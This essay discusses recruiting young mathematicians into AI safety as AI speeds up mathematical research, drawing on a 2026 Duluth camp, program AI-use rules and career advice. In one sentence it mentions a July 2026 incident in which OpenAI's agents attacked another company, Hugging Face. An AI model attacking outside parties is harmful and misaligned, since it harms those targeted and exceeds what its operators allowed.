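At Duluth in the summer of 2026, AI gave poor advice on what to work on. Some students put a lot of effort into unpromising conjectures it suggested, while others gave up too soon because it called a problem difficult. A few succeeded where it had rated the chances as low. Models may improve at this too. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) say that mathematicians will still be needed to formulate questions and decide which come first, but they concede that AI may eventually do this better too. They name AI safety as a promising field for mathematicians to work in. Both help run the high school program MIT PRIMES, so they have a stake in young people continuing to choose mathematics.

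Mathematicians could also have more work if AI makes proofs easier to produce and people then want many more of them. One speaker in *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about the future of mathematics departments, suggests this, and the other agrees but adds that it depends on demand. If AI cuts the human time behind each result to a tenth, total human work grows only if people want more than ten times as many results. It is easy to imagine demand growing that much in AI safety, where a company might want a new analysis of every model it trains.

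*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes how mathematicians absorb a new result by restating it in its natural form, connecting it to others and making it part of the standard toolkit. This is the slowest stage of research and the one that AI can speed up least, because it depends on experts reaching a consensus. It could keep mathematicians busy for decades, but a safety team with three months to decide whether to release a model can't wait for it.

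### Experienced researchers or teenagers

If the valuable work is checking and directing AI agents' work, experienced people have a large advantage. Defant and colleagues say an expert may quickly spot the gap in an AI's proof, while a novice could spend a week on technical details before finding it. Since agents produce work all day, an organization may gain more from one person who can tell good results from bad than from several who can't yet.

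OpenAI also responded to a shortage by using people who could already do research and could start at once. The effort its researchers put into safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026. The company attributed this to new hires, staff who moved over from other work, and the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount, which suggests that an additional team member is worth less than before.

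In the 2020 discussion, Benjamin Todd made a milder case for older recruits when he advised building good university groups first. That advice was sound when AI could do very little research, and it is stronger now because more is lost during the years a recruit spends preparing.

Shlegeris, however, observed that people seem harder to recruit as they get older, at least once they reach their thirties. A professor with a laboratory and a mortgage may be as valuable as five students but impossible to recruit. Some professors will still move, as Tsimerman did when he went to OpenAI. Events like those of 2026 may persuade more of them, especially mathematicians who have just watched AI solve the problems they were working on.

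Recruiting young people can also be insurance in case AI progresses slowly. Etingof and Gerovitch expect change in mathematics to lag behind AI because of high costs, restricted access and institutional inertia. If similar obstacles slow AI research, AI safety will still need people in 2040, when many of today's senior researchers will have retired. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities and funders prioritize training students and early-career mathematicians. The 32 mathematicians at the summit were considering mathematics as a whole, but any field that stopped training newcomers would risk having too few people when its senior researchers retired.

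Insurance against slow AI progress doesn't have to start at 16, though. Our camp student will be in college in 2030, when recruiters will know far more about the speed of AI progress. If it has slowed, they can approach her then and lose little. The camp's contribution is therefore the benefit of reaching her at 16 instead of 19. That could matter if she would otherwise have settled on another subject or a trading firm, but it is much smaller than the value of her whole career.

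Another argument for recruiting young people is that they pick up new tools quickly. The Duluth staff expected their students to overuse AI, but only a minority used it often. Many didn't know what the best models could do in mathematics and had to learn basics such as turning on a longer thinking mode. They did learn fast, becoming noticeably more confident after an informal seminar, but an experienced researcher could attend the same seminar and would be better at judging the AI's answers.

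### What programs now tell their students

High school and college programs mostly allow AI in research but protect the parts of the work that students learn from. MIT PRIMES's *AI Use in Student Mathematical Research* encourages students to use AI to find papers, explain definitions and write simple code. They need their mentor's permission before asking it for conjectures or the outline of a proof, and they may not use it on exercises their mentor sets. They also keep a log of their prompts and leave anything they can't explain out of their papers.

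The Duluth staff considered banning AI but decided that they couldn't enforce a ban fairly and that future mathematicians would need to use AI anyway. They suggested that students think hard about a problem for about a day before asking AI for help, arguing that people learn to do research by being stuck. This advice makes sense for a 40-year career but is harder to defend to a student who expects a four-year one, since she might contribute more by learning to direct agents straight away. But she could direct them badly if she had never worked through a hard proof herself, and nobody has yet compared the two kinds of training.

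AI has also affected how some programs find students. Canada used to offer a take-home test, the Repêchage, as one route toward its olympiad team. The cutoff for advancing recently reached a perfect score for the first time, and the organizers dropped the test over fears of cheating. In supervised contests, AI has hardly changed students' results, according to Bradford (2026), a high school student, in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*

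Teenagers are hearing very different career advice. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI company, told an audience at Berkeley that they might be graduating into "a profession that might not even exist," according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). Tsingos, a Harvard student of physics and mathematics, argues that people should keep studying mathematics for as long as they need to understand the world. Both could be right, since a subject can be worth learning even if few people are paid to do it. Etingof and Gerovitch report that some young people are having second thoughts about mathematics. Recruiters may find it easier to interest them in AI safety than they would have in 2020, but should tell them that AI could automate much of that work too.

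For 2027, the Duluth staff plan to add a weekly workshop on using AI and to offer more open-ended projects, in which students have to find their own questions. They tried several such projects in 2026. One student found so many promising directions that the staff had to forbid new results so that the student would start writing. Students who preferred a definite goal did less well. Olympiad problems all have definite goals, so a camp that chooses medalists may want to ask applicants about a question they came up with themselves.
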